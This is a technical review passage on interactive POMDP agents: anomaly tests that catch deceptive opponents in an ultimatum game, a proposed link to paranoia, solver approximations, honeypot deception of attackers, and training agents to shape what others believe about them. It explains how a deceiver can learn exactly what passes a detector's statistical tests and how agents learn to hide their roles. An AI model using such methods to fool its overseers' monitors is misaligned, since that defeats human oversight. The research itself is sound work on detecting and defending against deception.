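The receiver in the ultimatum game kept earning less than it expected, but its beliefs gave it no reason to respond, because Bayes' rule only compares the types in its prior with one another. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* that in type-based models generally, the posterior measures how likely each type is relative to the others, but doesn't show whether any of them is correct. The agent also can't simply rule a type out, because a type remains possible as long as it gave some probability to everything the agent has seen (*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, 2015), and a random sender could make any offer.

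Under the "random" type, an offer of 0.5 followed by eleven offers of 0.1 is exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of twelve. But the chance that a random sender makes eleven offers in a row that are all 0.1 or less is about 7 in a billion. The receiver could notice the mismatch by checking whether the sequence is typical of that type.

Alon and colleagues add such a check in the ℵ-IPOMDP, published in its final form in February 2026. The Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph) stands for the opponents that an agent cannot model. Their analogy is a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. The guards can notice that it is eating and not working without knowing what it is.

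### Two tests for each type

For every type it can model, the agent runs two tests after each round. The first asks whether the opponent's actions so far are typical of that type. It comes in two versions. The simpler one compares frequencies, and a type $\theta$ passes if

$$\big|\hat F(a)-F_\theta(a)\big|\le\delta\,F_\theta(a)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Here $\hat F(a)$ is the share of rounds in which the opponent chose $a$, $F_\theta(a)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ would choose it, and $\delta$ sets the tolerance.

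This version works badly on short histories. If a random sender makes five different offers in five rounds, each has a frequency of 0.2, more than twice the expected 0.09, and the other six offers have a frequency of zero. This sender would pass only if $\delta$ were at least 1.2, so Alon and colleagues vary $\delta$ with the number of rounds. The formula also assumes that the opponent draws every action independently from the same distribution, which a reactive sender does not do.

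The second version handles opponents whose behaviour changes over time. The agent simulates 200 action sequences for each type, then compresses each of them and the observed sequence with the file-compression program gzip. Repetition makes a file easier to compress, so twelve offers of 0.1 shrink more than twelve varied offers. A type passes if the observed compression ratio lies between the $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ quantiles of its simulated ratios, which is the middle 80 per cent when $\delta=0.1$. A larger $\delta$ narrows this range and makes the test stricter, whereas it makes the frequency version more lenient.

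Compression measures how varied the offers are, and ignores how generous they are. The other test covers that by looking at the agent's own reward. The agent simulates the total it would have earned by now against each type, and the type passes if the real total lies in the expected range:

$$q_\omega\le\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}r_\tau\le q_{1-\omega}$$

where $r_\tau$ is the reward in round $\tau$, and $q_\omega$ and $q_{1-\omega}$ are percentiles of the simulated totals.

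If a type fails either test in any round, the agent rules it out for good. Alon and colleagues justify this by the I-POMDP's assumption that an opponent's frame stays the same throughout the interaction.

The disguised sender from the previous section shows how the reward test works. Suppose the receiver accepts its third offer. The last column gives the expected range for a random sender when $\omega$ is 0.1, assuming for simplicity that the receiver would accept all of that sender's offers.

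| Round | Offer | Receiver's total so far | Expected range for a random sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, accepted | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1, refused | 0.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1, accepted | 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.2 |

The reactive types fail in the first round because they would usually open with something between 0.1 and 0.3, so 0.5 is too generous. The random type fails in the third. At that point, Bayes' rule has just made the receiver certain that the sender is random, but the tests have ruled out every type.

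### What to do when no type is left

As long as at least one type passes, the agent plans with its beliefs as usual. As written, the algorithm checks only that some type has passed, not that the agent believes in that type, so an agent could go on trusting a type that has already failed.

When every type has failed, the agent switches to an out-of-belief policy, a fallback that doesn't depend on its model of the opponent. The right fallback depends on the game. If one player's gain is the other's loss, Alon and colleagues use minimax, in which the agent assumes the opponent will do whatever hurts the agent most and chooses the action with the best worst case.

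Minimax is little help in the ultimatum game. The worst possible sender always offers nothing, and every policy earns zero against that sender, so a minimax receiver has no reason to refuse an offer of 0.1. For games in which the players' interests partly coincide, Alon and colleagues use a grim trigger, which answers any breach with permanent non-cooperation. In the ultimatum game, the receiver then refuses every remaining offer, and both players get nothing.

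*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an agent for zero-sum games that starts with an equilibrium strategy, which is safe against any opponent, and uses a model to exploit its opponent only if the opening rounds reveal a clear weakness. An ℵ-IPOMDP agent instead trusts its model from the start and switches to a safe strategy when a test fails. It can exploit a simple opponent sooner, but a deceiver can take advantage of it until that first failed test.

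### Results in the ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues tested a DoM(0) receiver with these additions against a random sender and two DoM(1) senders, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. They tried five values each of $\delta$ and $\omega$. They report 50 runs for each combination in the text, but 20 in the caption of the results figure.

Both DoM(1) senders still tried to pass as random, but the reward test forced them to be more generous and the compression test forced them to vary their offers. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\omega=0.3$, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

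A lower ratio doesn't guarantee that the receiver earns more. Suppose the sender would otherwise keep 0.9 of each unit and give away 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. A 40 per cent cut brings the ratio to 5.4 to 1 and raises the receiver's share to about 0.16 a round. If the tests then end the game after six rounds, the receiver earns 0.94, less than the 1.2 it would earn by accepting 0.1 twelve times. The low-threshold sender did set off the compression test after six rounds when $\delta$ was 0.3.

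Alon and colleagues therefore also report the receiver's average reward per round. They compare it with 0.1, which they call the "sucker payoff".

| Sender | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at lenient settings, and far less at strict ones |
| DoM(1), threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Higher at most settings, and about double at one combination, but less than half at some |
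| DoM(1), threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Higher only when $\delta$ and $\omega$ are both 0.1 |

The doubling came from a low $\delta$ and a small $\omega$. The paper describes this small $\omega$ as a "tighter" bound on reward, but in its algorithm a small $\omega$ widens the range, as another of its captions states. Anyone reusing the settings would need to check them first.

The results also changed before publication. An earlier version, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), reported that the receiver's reward against DoM(1) senders ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round. It also attributed the detection at $\delta=0.1$ and $\omega=0.3$ to the compression test, whereas the final version attributes it to the reward test.

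In the final version, the reward test usually detected the deceiver first across settings. The compression test came first more often when the reward range was wide. It also made more of the early detections against the low-threshold sender, which can be generous enough to pass the reward test but tends to repeat itself.

### Results in the zero-sum game

In the game with rows and columns, the DoM(1) row player needs protection. It loses 2 points a round when a DoM(2) column player recognizes its bluff and chooses "right". Without the tests, the row player attributes these unexpected choices to softmax noise.

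That explanation is very unlikely, because at the simulations' temperature of 0.1, a DoM(0) column player that had believed the bluff would choose "right" only about twice in a billion rounds. The row player still accepts the explanation because its prior contains no better one.

Alon and colleagues rely on the frequency test, because the reward test doesn't work when players see no payoffs until the end. A column player that should nearly always choose "left" but keeps choosing "right" clearly fails the frequency test, and the row player switches to minimax. In game 1, the bottom row can lose 2 points and the top row never earns less than 0, so the row player chooses the top row. An honest row player would make the same choice. The column player responds by choosing the column that gives both players 0.

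The row player goes from losing 2 a round to breaking even, without having worked out what its opponent was doing. The result is clearer than in the ultimatum game, partly because the predicted behaviour is nearly deterministic, so one unexpected move is strong evidence. Minimax also offers a guarantee that the grim trigger lacks, since the top row can't lose however clever the column player is.

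### Why the threat deters

Permanent refusal also hurts the receiver, but not by much. If the receiver refuses an offer of 0.1, it loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9. It is harder to make the sender believe that the receiver will refuse. A receiver that only wanted to maximise its reward in that round would accept the 0.1 once it was offered, so a clever sender could dismiss an ordinary threat as a bluff.

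The ℵ-IPOMDP solves this by building the refusal into the receiver's algorithm. A DoM(1) sender's simulation of the receiver then includes the tests and the grim trigger, so the sender can work out in advance which offers would end the game. The same deeper reasoning that allowed it to deceive the receiver also lets it predict that taking the deception too far would reduce its reward.

The high-threshold sender shows this most clearly. It gains only from offers below 0.5, and a random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a convincing imitation leaves it little profit. If it has to keep the receiver's total within the expected range for all twelve rounds, it must give away at least about 4.6 when $\omega$ is 0.1 and 5.4 when $\omega$ is 0.3, so its total gain above its threshold is at most 1.4 or 0.6, respectively. Opening with 0.5 and then offering 0.1 every time would earn it 4.4 from an unprotected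 receiver. In the simulations, this sender engaged with the receiver only when both parameters were low.

*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) uses a similar threat between two learning agents. Each follows a prescribed learning algorithm and starts to punish the other if it detects that the other has deviated. These agents know exactly what the other is supposed to do, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game has only a list of guesses about the sender and punishes any sender who fits none of them.

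Deterrence also requires an opponent that can foresee the punishment and change its behavior. A random sender can do neither, and a deceiver that mistakes the receiver for an unprotected one won't be deterred. Once the tests catch such a deceiver, both players earn nothing for the rest of the game, and the receiver's refusal only stops the sender from profiting.

### How deceivers adapt to the tests

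Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the tests work. The low-threshold sender uses this knowledge to find the cheapest series of offers that still passes them. It poses as random for as long as that is profitable, then makes an offer that ends the game. Alon and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The tests don't make the sender reveal its type, and they even give it a reason to get better at posing as random.

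They answer that a deceiver must give up more to disguise itself better. To gain from posing as another type, it must at some point act in a way that type would not. If it never does, the receiver is responding well to the behaviour it faces, and the deception does no harm.

This argument works best when the stakes are spread evenly over many rounds. If an opponent saves its lie for one large prize, the reward test would detect the lie only after the listener had acted on it, and the threat of permanent refusal would not deter a speaker that already had what it wanted. Alon and colleagues acknowledge the problem of last-minute betrayal, using the witch in "Hansel and Gretel" as an example, but their mechanism doesn't defend against it. Their simulations also contain no messages. A listener could apply the same tests to what a speaker says and to the rewards the speaker gets from being believed,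 but nobody in this line of work has yet measured how well this protects the listener.

The tests are also passive, in that the agent only watches. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured how much this matters with an earlier test of the same general kind. Their agent samples actions from its model of the opponent, scores them against the actions it has seen, and rejects the model if the difference would be very unlikely by chance. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each with opponents that ignored the agent and followed randomly drawn probabilities. The test was often close to 100 per cent accurate. The main exception was a score based only on overall frequencies, which was very poor at rejecting wrong models because the averages were all alike.

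When opponents adapted to the agent, the test still accepted correct models but missed many wrong ones. A model may be wrong only about how the opponent would respond to actions the agent never takes. The test caught more of these errors when the agent acted at random. In the ultimatum game, a receiver that accepts every offer can't learn whether a refusal would bring a better one. It could refuse once to find out, but the ℵ-IPOMDP has no procedure for choosing such experiments. Alon and colleagues leave that for later work.

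### How often the tests accuse the innocent

The final version of the paper adds an analysis of false alarms, in which the receiver gives up on a sender that really is random. With $\delta$ and $\omega$ both at 0.1, this happens in fewer than half of the runs, but at strict settings it happens in nearly all of them. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive".

Much of this follows from how the tests work. With $\omega=0.1$, the expected range leaves out the top and bottom tenth of simulated totals, so about one random sender in five falls outside it each round. In the first round, a random sender fails if it offers 0 or 1, with probability 2/11, or 0.18. With $\omega=0.3$, only offers from 0.3 to 0.7 pass, and the probability of failing rises to 6/11, or 0.55. The sender faces two such tests in each of twelve rounds, and a single failure rules it out permanently.

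Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rejected a model only when the probability of so large a difference was below 1 per cent. Guaranteeing at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole ultimatum game would require each of the 24 tests to fail an innocent sender no more than about 0.2 per cent of the time. The agent would need far more than 200 simulations to estimate such extreme percentiles. The wider range would also help deceivers, because a sender could get through twelve rounds by giving away about 2.6 in total, compared with 4.6 for the range at $\omega=0.1$. But 2.6 is still more than the 1.6 that the receiver would get from one offer of 0.5 and eleven of 0.1, so a much more cautious detector could still help the receiver.

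No setting works best against every sender. The receiver can tune its tests to limit false accusations against the types it knows, but it can't tune them to catch deceivers because it has no model of one. The right setting also depends on how common deceivers are. At lenient settings, the tests reduce the receiver's reward by about 0.1 a round against a random sender, which is roughly what they add in the best case against the low-threshold deceiver. If half the senders were random, the gains would at best offset the losses.

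Some false alarms are not due to chance. The reward test also fails a type when the agent earns more than expected, so an unusually generous partner can provoke permanent refusal. Alon and colleagues suggest that designers could make the test react only to low rewards, though unexpected generosity might also be the start of a trick.

A second kind of false alarm arises because Alon and colleagues let an agent at DoM($k$) model only opponents at exactly DoM($k-1$), so a simpler opponent's behaviour can fit the agent's model as badly as a deeper one's. The 2005 definition of the I-POMDP would avoid this, since it allows an agent to model every lower level. More generally, a test may fail because the agent was wrong about the opponent's payoffs or about how noisy the opponent's choices are, but Alon and colleagues assume that a failure means the opponent reasons at an unmodelled depth.

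They suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of fit, so that the response could be milder when the evidence is weak. The receiver might also warn the sender before giving up on it, but that would require a communicative model such as the CIPOMDP.

### Reading intent into random behaviour

An agent could try to avoid needing such tests by reasoning more deeply. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* examines the downsides of this when the other player is simple. It uses the same twelve-round ultimatum game, now with a DoM(2) receiver that knows a DoM(1) sender may pose as random. The players' choices contain very little noise, and the results are averages over 20 runs for each pair.

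The deeper receiver does well against the deceiver it expects. It recognises the disguise and deceives the sender in return, by refusing low offers as if it needed at least 0.35. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 then improves its offers.

The same knowledge slows the receiver down when the sender really is random. It takes five rounds on average to conclude that the sender is random, while a DoM(0) receiver takes two. Random offers are weaker evidence of a random sender to a receiver that knows a deceiver would make them too.

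The receiver loses more by misjudging the reactive senders, which raise their offers whenever it refuses. The DoM(2) receiver considers only DoM(1) senders and random ones. A reactive sender's low opening offers don't fit a DoM(1) sender posing as random, so the receiver concludes that the sender must be random and accepts. The sender then has no reason to offer more. In the earlier illustration, a receiver that refused five times and then accepted 0.6 earned 4.2 in total, while one that accepted the opening offer of 0.1 and everything after it would earn at most 1.2. The receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake, because only a refusal would produce it.

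The study defines "overmentalizing" as attributing more complex reasoning to someone than they are doing. In its everyday example, a friend who doesn't wave back may not have seen you, but you could conclude that they saw you and ignored you, or even that they followed you to that street to upset you by pretending not to see you. The study proposes that paranoia may involve overmentalizing. Alon contrasts this with the common view that people with paranoia have a deficient theory of mind.

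The simulations support only part of this account. The receiver is slow to accept that a random sender is random, which resembles suspicion. But when it loses heavily to a reactive sender, it has wrongly concluded that nobody is responding to it, and it becomes docile. This error is the opposite of persecutory belief, in which a person sees too much intention in others.

When the authors made all the non-random agents' choices much noisier, the DoM(2) receiver mistook a random sender for a benign DoM(1) sender choosing erratically. They conclude that unpredictable behaviour arouses suspicion only when the observer thinks it is deliberate.

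### Two kinds of misplaced suspicion

Alon and colleagues offer the ℵ-IPOMDP's false alarms as a second possible explanation of paranoia, one that doesn't need deep reasoning. A shallow agent with oversensitive tests can feel that something is wrong without having any idea what. The two accounts predict different mistakes:

| Partner | Shallow agent with the tests | Deep reasoner without them |
|---|---|---|
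| Random sender | Often gives up on it for good | Suspects a disguise for a few rounds, then accepts its offers |
| Reactive sender | Has the right model, but may reject it by chance | Takes it for random and accepts too little |
| Disguised sender | Limits its gains or ends the game | Sees through it and obtains better offers |

The deep reasoner's suspicion can fade because it keeps updating its beliefs and still considers it possible that its partner acts randomly, whereas the shallow agent's suspicion is permanent by design. However, the shallow agent doesn't invent a motive for its partner, and doing so is a central feature of persecutory delusions. Including a partner that is more generous than expected in an experiment could help to separate the two accounts. The shallow agent's tests would react to this partner, while a deep reasoner would react only if the generosity fitted a trick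 it thought the partner might be playing.

The 2024 study proposes that people play the ultimatum game against computer partners that reason to different depths. It predicts that people with high paranoia will reason too deeply about simple partners but do as well as others against deceptive ones. So far the evidence for its account of paranoia comes from simulations, and research on patients is mixed. *Two Sides of Theory of Mind* reports that people with paranoid schizophrenia saw randomly moving shapes as less random than healthy participants did, as the account would suggest. But those in an acute state tended to humanise the shapes less when the movements were meant to suggest thoughts and feelings.

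The review *How does insecure attachment lead to paranoia?* found little research on whether paranoia is related to how people reason about minds. The studies it describes found no relation, but they were too small to settle the question and covered only the early stages of psychosis. In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) attribute paranoia to a problem in how people revise beliefs in general. This account resembles a faulty anomaly detector more than excessive reasoning about other minds.

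One remedy for an artificial agent is to spread its prior over opponents with different depths of reasoning, so that it can recognise a simple partner. This takes more computation and leaves out any opponent that reasons more deeply than the agent, so the agent would still need to test whether its model fits. Alon's current work aims to develop agents that adjust their depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation.

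## Solving the models in practice

An agent that considers more kinds of opponent is harder to fool, but each kind adds another decision problem to solve. Even the tiger game soon has too many possibilities for a computer to work through.

### Why the work grows so fast

One reason is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon. In the version of the game with creaking doors, an agent has three actions and six possible observations, because it hears one of two growls along with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or no creak. There are 18 possible histories after one step, 5,832 after three and about 3.6 trillion after ten. The number of plans grows even faster, because a plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. There are 2,187 plans for two steps and about $3\times10^{20}$ for three. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz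 call this the curse of history.

The other problem is the curse of dimensionality, the difficulty of representing a belief over many possibilities. Ordinary POMDPs have this problem too, but an I-POMDP pairs every state of the world with models of $j$, and $i$ has to solve each model before it can predict $j$'s actions. If there are $M$ models to consider at each level, solving a level-$l$ I-POMDP means solving about $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. The number of models also grows during the game. After one round of listening, a single model of $j$ can turn into six, one for each observation $j$ may have made.

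Solving an interactive POMDP with a finite horizon and a bounded number of models is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. Known exact methods can take exponential time in the worst case. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no program can always determine whether some plan reaches a given expected reward. If rewards are discounted, value iteration can still get as close to the best value as the user likes, but it may never answer a question that depends on the exact value.

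Both results also hold for a single agent's POMDP, so the extra cost of modelling $j$ shows up mainly in the factor $M^l$.

Messages add to what an agent can do and to what it can observe. Gmytrasiewicz allows a message to state any probability, which makes the number of messages infinite. Suppose the agents talk only about the tiger and round to the nearest tenth, which leaves twelve messages, counting silence. In the game without creaks, a step has 6 possible combinations of action and observation if nobody can speak. With messages, an agent has 36 combinations of action and message sent, and 24 of growl and message received, so a step has 864 possibilities. Over three steps, the total rises from 216 to about 645 million.

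Softmax choice adds further computation because the listener needs to know what every possible message would have been worth to each type of speaker to judge how sincere a message is, whereas with a strict optimiser it needs only the best ones. But many messages would lead a literal listener to do the same thing, so a solver could reduce the work by grouping them.

### Sampling beliefs and limiting plans

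The interactive particle filter, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz described in full in 2009, replaces an exact belief with a sample of interactive states, called particles. In the earlier example of two listeners with 60 per cent accurate hearing, suppose $i$ has 100 particles, 50 with the tiger on the left and 50 with it on the right. For each particle, $i$ solves $j$'s model to find $j$'s action, which here is always to listen. Agent $i$ then draws a growl for $j$ to hear and updates $j$'s belief. In a typical draw, $j$ comes to think the tiger is more likely on the left in 30 of the 50 "tiger left" particles and in 20 of the 50 "tiger right" particles.

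Agent $i$ now hears a growl from the left. It gives each "tiger left" particle a weight of 0.6 and each "tiger right" particle a weight of 0.4, then draws 100 new particles in proportion to these weights. On average, 36 have the tiger on the left and $j$ leaning left, 24 have the tiger on the left and $j$ leaning right, 16 have the tiger on the right and $j$ leaning left, and 24 have the tiger on the right and $j$ leaning right. These averages match the exact probabilities of 0.36, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.24, though the counts in any one run would differ somewhat.

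The filter gives up exactness to concentrate on likely cases, but nesting still multiplies the number of particles. If $j$ also models $i$, each particle must contain a set of particles for $j$'s belief, so using 100 per level requires 10,000 at level 2 and a million at level 3. The filter also doesn't reduce the number of possible histories, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz sample observations when they look ahead, which leaves the agent without a plan for some unlikely ones. They report computational savings over a method that covers the belief space with a regular grid, and they apply the filter to small test problems and a reconnaissance problem for an uninhabited aircraft. Their error bounds apply only at level 1.

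Point-based value iteration limits the number of plans instead. An exact solver stores every plan that is best at some belief, while a point-based solver stores only plans that are best at one of a selected set of beliefs. With 200 selected beliefs, it needs to store at most 200 plans. It may choose a poor plan at beliefs far from the selected ones.

*Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs* (Perez Barrenechea, 2007) extended this method to nested beliefs. The solver starts with a finite set of models of $j$ and adds only the models $j$ could reach from them. On the tiger game and a machine-maintenance problem, it reached the same performance as the particle filter in much less time, at levels 1 and 2. It also computes its plans in advance without needing to know the agent's starting belief, which the particle filter requires.

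### Merging models that behave alike

Many models of $j$ differ in ways that don't matter to $i$. If $j$ has listened ten times, it may have heard any of 1,024 sequences of growls. Only the difference between the numbers of left and right growls affects its belief, so just 11 beliefs are possible. If $j$ has one action left, it will open the left door, listen or open the right door, depending on its belief. Agent $i$ can therefore replace the 1,024 models with three without loss.

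Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) used this idea to reduce the infinite space of models to a finite one, and computed a complete optimal solution for the tiger game. But a solver has to determine how models behave before it can identify which are equivalent.

In *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi, Zeng and Chen instead group models with nearby beliefs and keep a fixed number of representatives at each step, so the number of models stops growing with time. This can cause errors near a decision threshold. With one action left, for example, $j$ listens at a belief of 0.89 but opens a door at 0.91. Doshi and colleagues bound the resulting error in $j$'s predicted policy for two agents, and report computational savings on the tiger and machine-maintenance problems.

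### Assuming that the state is visible

Another way to reduce computation is to use a nested MDP, which assumes that the modeled agents can see the state of the world. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP without the uncertainty about the state.) Since $j$ sees the state, $i$ doesn't have to track $j$'s beliefs about it, and $j$'s policy is a list of actions, one for each state. If every agent's frame is known, each extra level adds one more MDP to solve instead of multiplying the number of problems.

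This shortcut suits cases where $j$ can see most of what matters, but it fails badly in the tiger game. A $j$ that could see the tiger would open the other door at every step, so $i$ would expect the tiger to move every round. A single growl with 85 per cent accuracy would never make $i$ sure enough to open a door. $i$ would keep listening for ever, even if the real $j$ was listening too.

IPOMDP-Net (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2019) builds planning with nested beliefs into a neural network. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes it as a multi-agent extension of QMDP-net, a network whose layers carry out Bayesian updates and an approximate planning method called QMDP. Such a network has the advantage that training can adjust the model and the planner together.

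QMDP planning scores each action as if the agent were about to learn the true state right after acting, so it undervalues evidence that builds up slowly. In the original tiger problem with 65 per cent accurate hearing, the best policy keeps listening until it has heard five more growls from one side than the other. A QMDP planner would open a door at a lead of four, because its belief is then above 0.9 and it places no value on more evidence.

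### Tree search and a simpler model of communication

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. IPOMCP applies it to I-POMDPs. Each simulation draws an interactive state from $i$'s belief and uses the model of $j$ in that state to choose $j$'s actions. The search doesn't have to list every future, but after a limited number of simulations, the action that looks best may not be the best. It still needs predictions of the lower-level agents' actions.

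A common rule for choosing which action to simulate next is to take the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to this point in the tree, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there, and $C$ controls how much it explores. Suppose that in 100 visits one action has averaged 0.5 over 80 trials and another has averaged 0.2 over 5 trials. With $C=1$ they score 0.74 and 1.16, so the search tries the second again in case its early results were unlucky.

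Miura and Zilberstein use this rule in their communicative observer-aware MDP, the special case of the CIPOMDP in which a passive observer tries to work out an agent's goal. Because the observer's type is known and both sides can see the state, the agent always knows exactly what the observer believes. It needs only one interactive state at each step instead of a distribution over many. But its reward depends on the observer's belief, which depends on everything the agent has done and said, so the agent can't plan from the physical state alone. The problem is still PSPACE-hard. (Miura and Zilberstein state that it is PSPACE-complete, but their proof shows only hardness.)

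In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, the agent has nine moves and up to five messages, including silence. An ordinary tree search has to try all 45 combinations at least once at every point. That includes sending "blue" with each of the nine moves, even when the agent wants to reveal that its goal is green. Miura and Zilberstein have the search pick a message first and then a move. After a few poor results with "blue", the search rarely tries it again.

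The tests used 60 random mazes and 30 recycling problems, with 10,000 simulations for each step. In half the mazes, the agent earned a reward for hiding its goal instead of revealing it. In the recycling problems, a robot arm sometimes drops an item in the wrong bin, and an observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot doesn't know where the item belongs. The robot can announce which bin it is aiming for, but doing so reduces its reward. Splitting the choice helped most clearly in the recycling problems. It made less difference in the mazes, and did worse in only a few cases.

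### Learning a model that nobody supplies

The methods so far need to be told how the world works and how well each agent hears. Ng, Boakye and colleagues, in *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs*, let an agent learn these probabilities by counting, much as the literal listener learned what messages mean. If $\phi^a_{ss'}$ is the number of times that joint action $a$ has led from $s$ to $s'$, the agent's estimate is

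$$T_\phi(s,a,s')=\frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}}.$$

Like the literal listener, the agent has to include these counts in its belief, along with the counts of what each agent has observed, which makes the state space very large. By Ng and colleagues' formula, a game with two states and six observations has up to 36 million combinations of states and observation counts after ten observations, even without any models of $j$.

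They therefore use a version of the particle filter. In their main test on the tiger game, with one level of nesting and two steps of planning, one agent had to learn its own observation probabilities while its opponent already knew the correct ones. The table gives averages over 200 simulations of 100 episodes each. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned probabilities at the end.

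| Particles | Time (seconds) | Remaining error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.21 | −15.9 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 0.52 | −6.3 |
| 16 | 4.53 | 0.26 | −1.8 |

Each time the number of particles doubles, the error roughly halves, but the computation takes four to five times as long. Agents also learned more slowly when both were learning.

Agents gained less from learning about their opponent than from learning about themselves. An agent that learned both its own and its opponent's probabilities earned less than one that started with the correct figures for the opponent, and about the same as one that used wrong figures throughout. Ng and colleagues suggest that an agent expecting a poorly informed opponent spends more time listening. Their agents knew each other's payoffs, so the test doesn't show whether the method could distinguish a friendly agent from a hostile one.

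To learn more about $j$, agent $i$ can sample whole intentional models, so that each particle contains a guess about $j$'s frame and belief. Suppose $i$ thinks that $j$'s hearing accuracy is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.6, and that $j$ opens a door as soon as it is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. After listening twice, a $j$ with good hearing would have a 0.745 probability of being ready to open a door, while a $j$ with poor hearing could not be ready yet. If $j$ listens a third time, $i$'s probability that $j$ hears well falls from 0.5 to 0.20. When $i$ resamples, a larger share of its particles will represent a $j$ with poor hearing.

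The same evidence can fit a $j$ that hears well but is more afraid of the tiger, since that $j$ would also listen for longer. If the samples include both kinds, watching $j$ listen won't separate them. An agent that only needs to predict $j$ could instead learn a simpler model, such as the finite-state controllers that Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016) learned for other agents.

### Deceiving an attacker to learn its intent

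Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020) applied an I-POMDP to computer security in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*. Their defender runs a honeypot, a computer that contains nothing of value and is set up to attract intruders. Ordinary honeypots mostly waste an attacker's time and record what it does, but this defender uses the honeypot to try to find out what the attacker wants.

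There are three types of attacker. One wants to steal sensitive data, such as employees' private records, another wants to alter data that a business needs to operate, and the third wants lasting access to the computer with full privileges. The level-1 defender models each type as a level-0 agent with its own frame.

The state has 4,608 possible values, described by eleven variables that include which decoys are present, what privileges the attacker has and whether it has found any data. The attacker has nine actions and 48 possible observations. Shinde and colleagues use a factored model, which stores how each variable depends on the others instead of listing every pair of states. They solve it with a point-based method, using 200 beliefs and models of the attacker reachable within five steps. This took about 6 minutes on a desktop processor with 64 GB of memory.

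The defender can plant or remove decoy data, add known vulnerabilities and misreport the attacker's privileges. It always knows when the attacker touches a decoy, but otherwise relies on noisy system logs, in which different kinds of search look alike. The attacker can't tell decoys from real data, but it knows that a computer in this model holds only one kind of valuable data, so finding both kinds makes it suspicious.

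The defender therefore first misleads the attacker about the attacker's own privileges, which makes the attacker more likely to start searching. Once the defender has inferred the attacker's likely goal from the logs, it plants a suitable decoy and watches what happens. Shinde and colleagues compared this policy with two passive honeypots over 30 simulated trials, each with a randomly chosen type of attacker.

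| Defender | Average steps before the attacker left | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 4.30 ± 0.16 | 7 |
| All decoys and vulnerabilities from the start | 3.26 ± 0.20 | 5 |
| I-POMDP | 5.90 ± 0.24 | 9 |

Indiscriminate deception held the attacker for less time than no deception did, because the attacker often found the wrong kind of data and left.

The longer engagements also helped the defender identify the attacker's type. The study scores this by the negative logarithm of the probability that the defender assigns to the true type. The score is about 1.1 if the defender considers the three types equally likely, and zero if it is certain and right. The I-POMDP defender often reached zero within six steps, and the passive defenders did worse. In a further test on real computers, with working exploits and live log analysis, the I-POMDP defender again kept the attacker engaged longer.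 Its score came close to zero but didn't reach it, because the logs were harder to interpret.

The attackers in both tests followed the best policies for the same level-0 models that the defender had in its prior. A human intruder might fit none of them. The deception also depends on the attacker not expecting it. When the defender's model gave the attacker a belief of just 0.1 that there were decoys, the attacker often left quickly. Since both of the other defenders were passive, the study doesn't show whether a simple adaptive rule, such as waiting three steps and then planting one decoy, would have worked nearly as well.

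### Training agents to shape beliefs

Sane and colleagues also use a model of what others believe, but they train a policy with it instead of solving an I-POMDP. Their May 2026 method is for games in which each player has a hidden role. The agent estimates how its actions change the probabilities that observers assign to its possible roles.

Let $b_t$ be an observer's belief about the agent's role, and let $\ell_t$ list the logarithms of the probabilities that each role would have taken the agent's latest action. Bayes' rule can then be written as

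$$b_{t+1}=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell_t+\log b_t).$$

For example, if an observer thinks the agent is a spy with probability 0.4, and the agent does something that a loyal player is twice as likely as a spy to do, the probability falls to 0.25. This formula has a simple derivative, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the agent's policy would change the belief. With two roles, the derivative of a role's probability $b$ with respect to its own entry in $\ell_t$ is $b(1-b)$. This is 0.24 when the belief is 0.4 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so a small change in $\ell_t$ has little effect on an observer that is almost certain.

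A second network, the critic, learns to predict reward from the agent's observation and the observers' beliefs. The algorithm computes how those beliefs change over $k$ updates and adjusts the policy to produce beliefs for which the critic predicts more reward. The agent receives no reward specifically for deceiving or being open, but it can learn to hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies if that helps it win.

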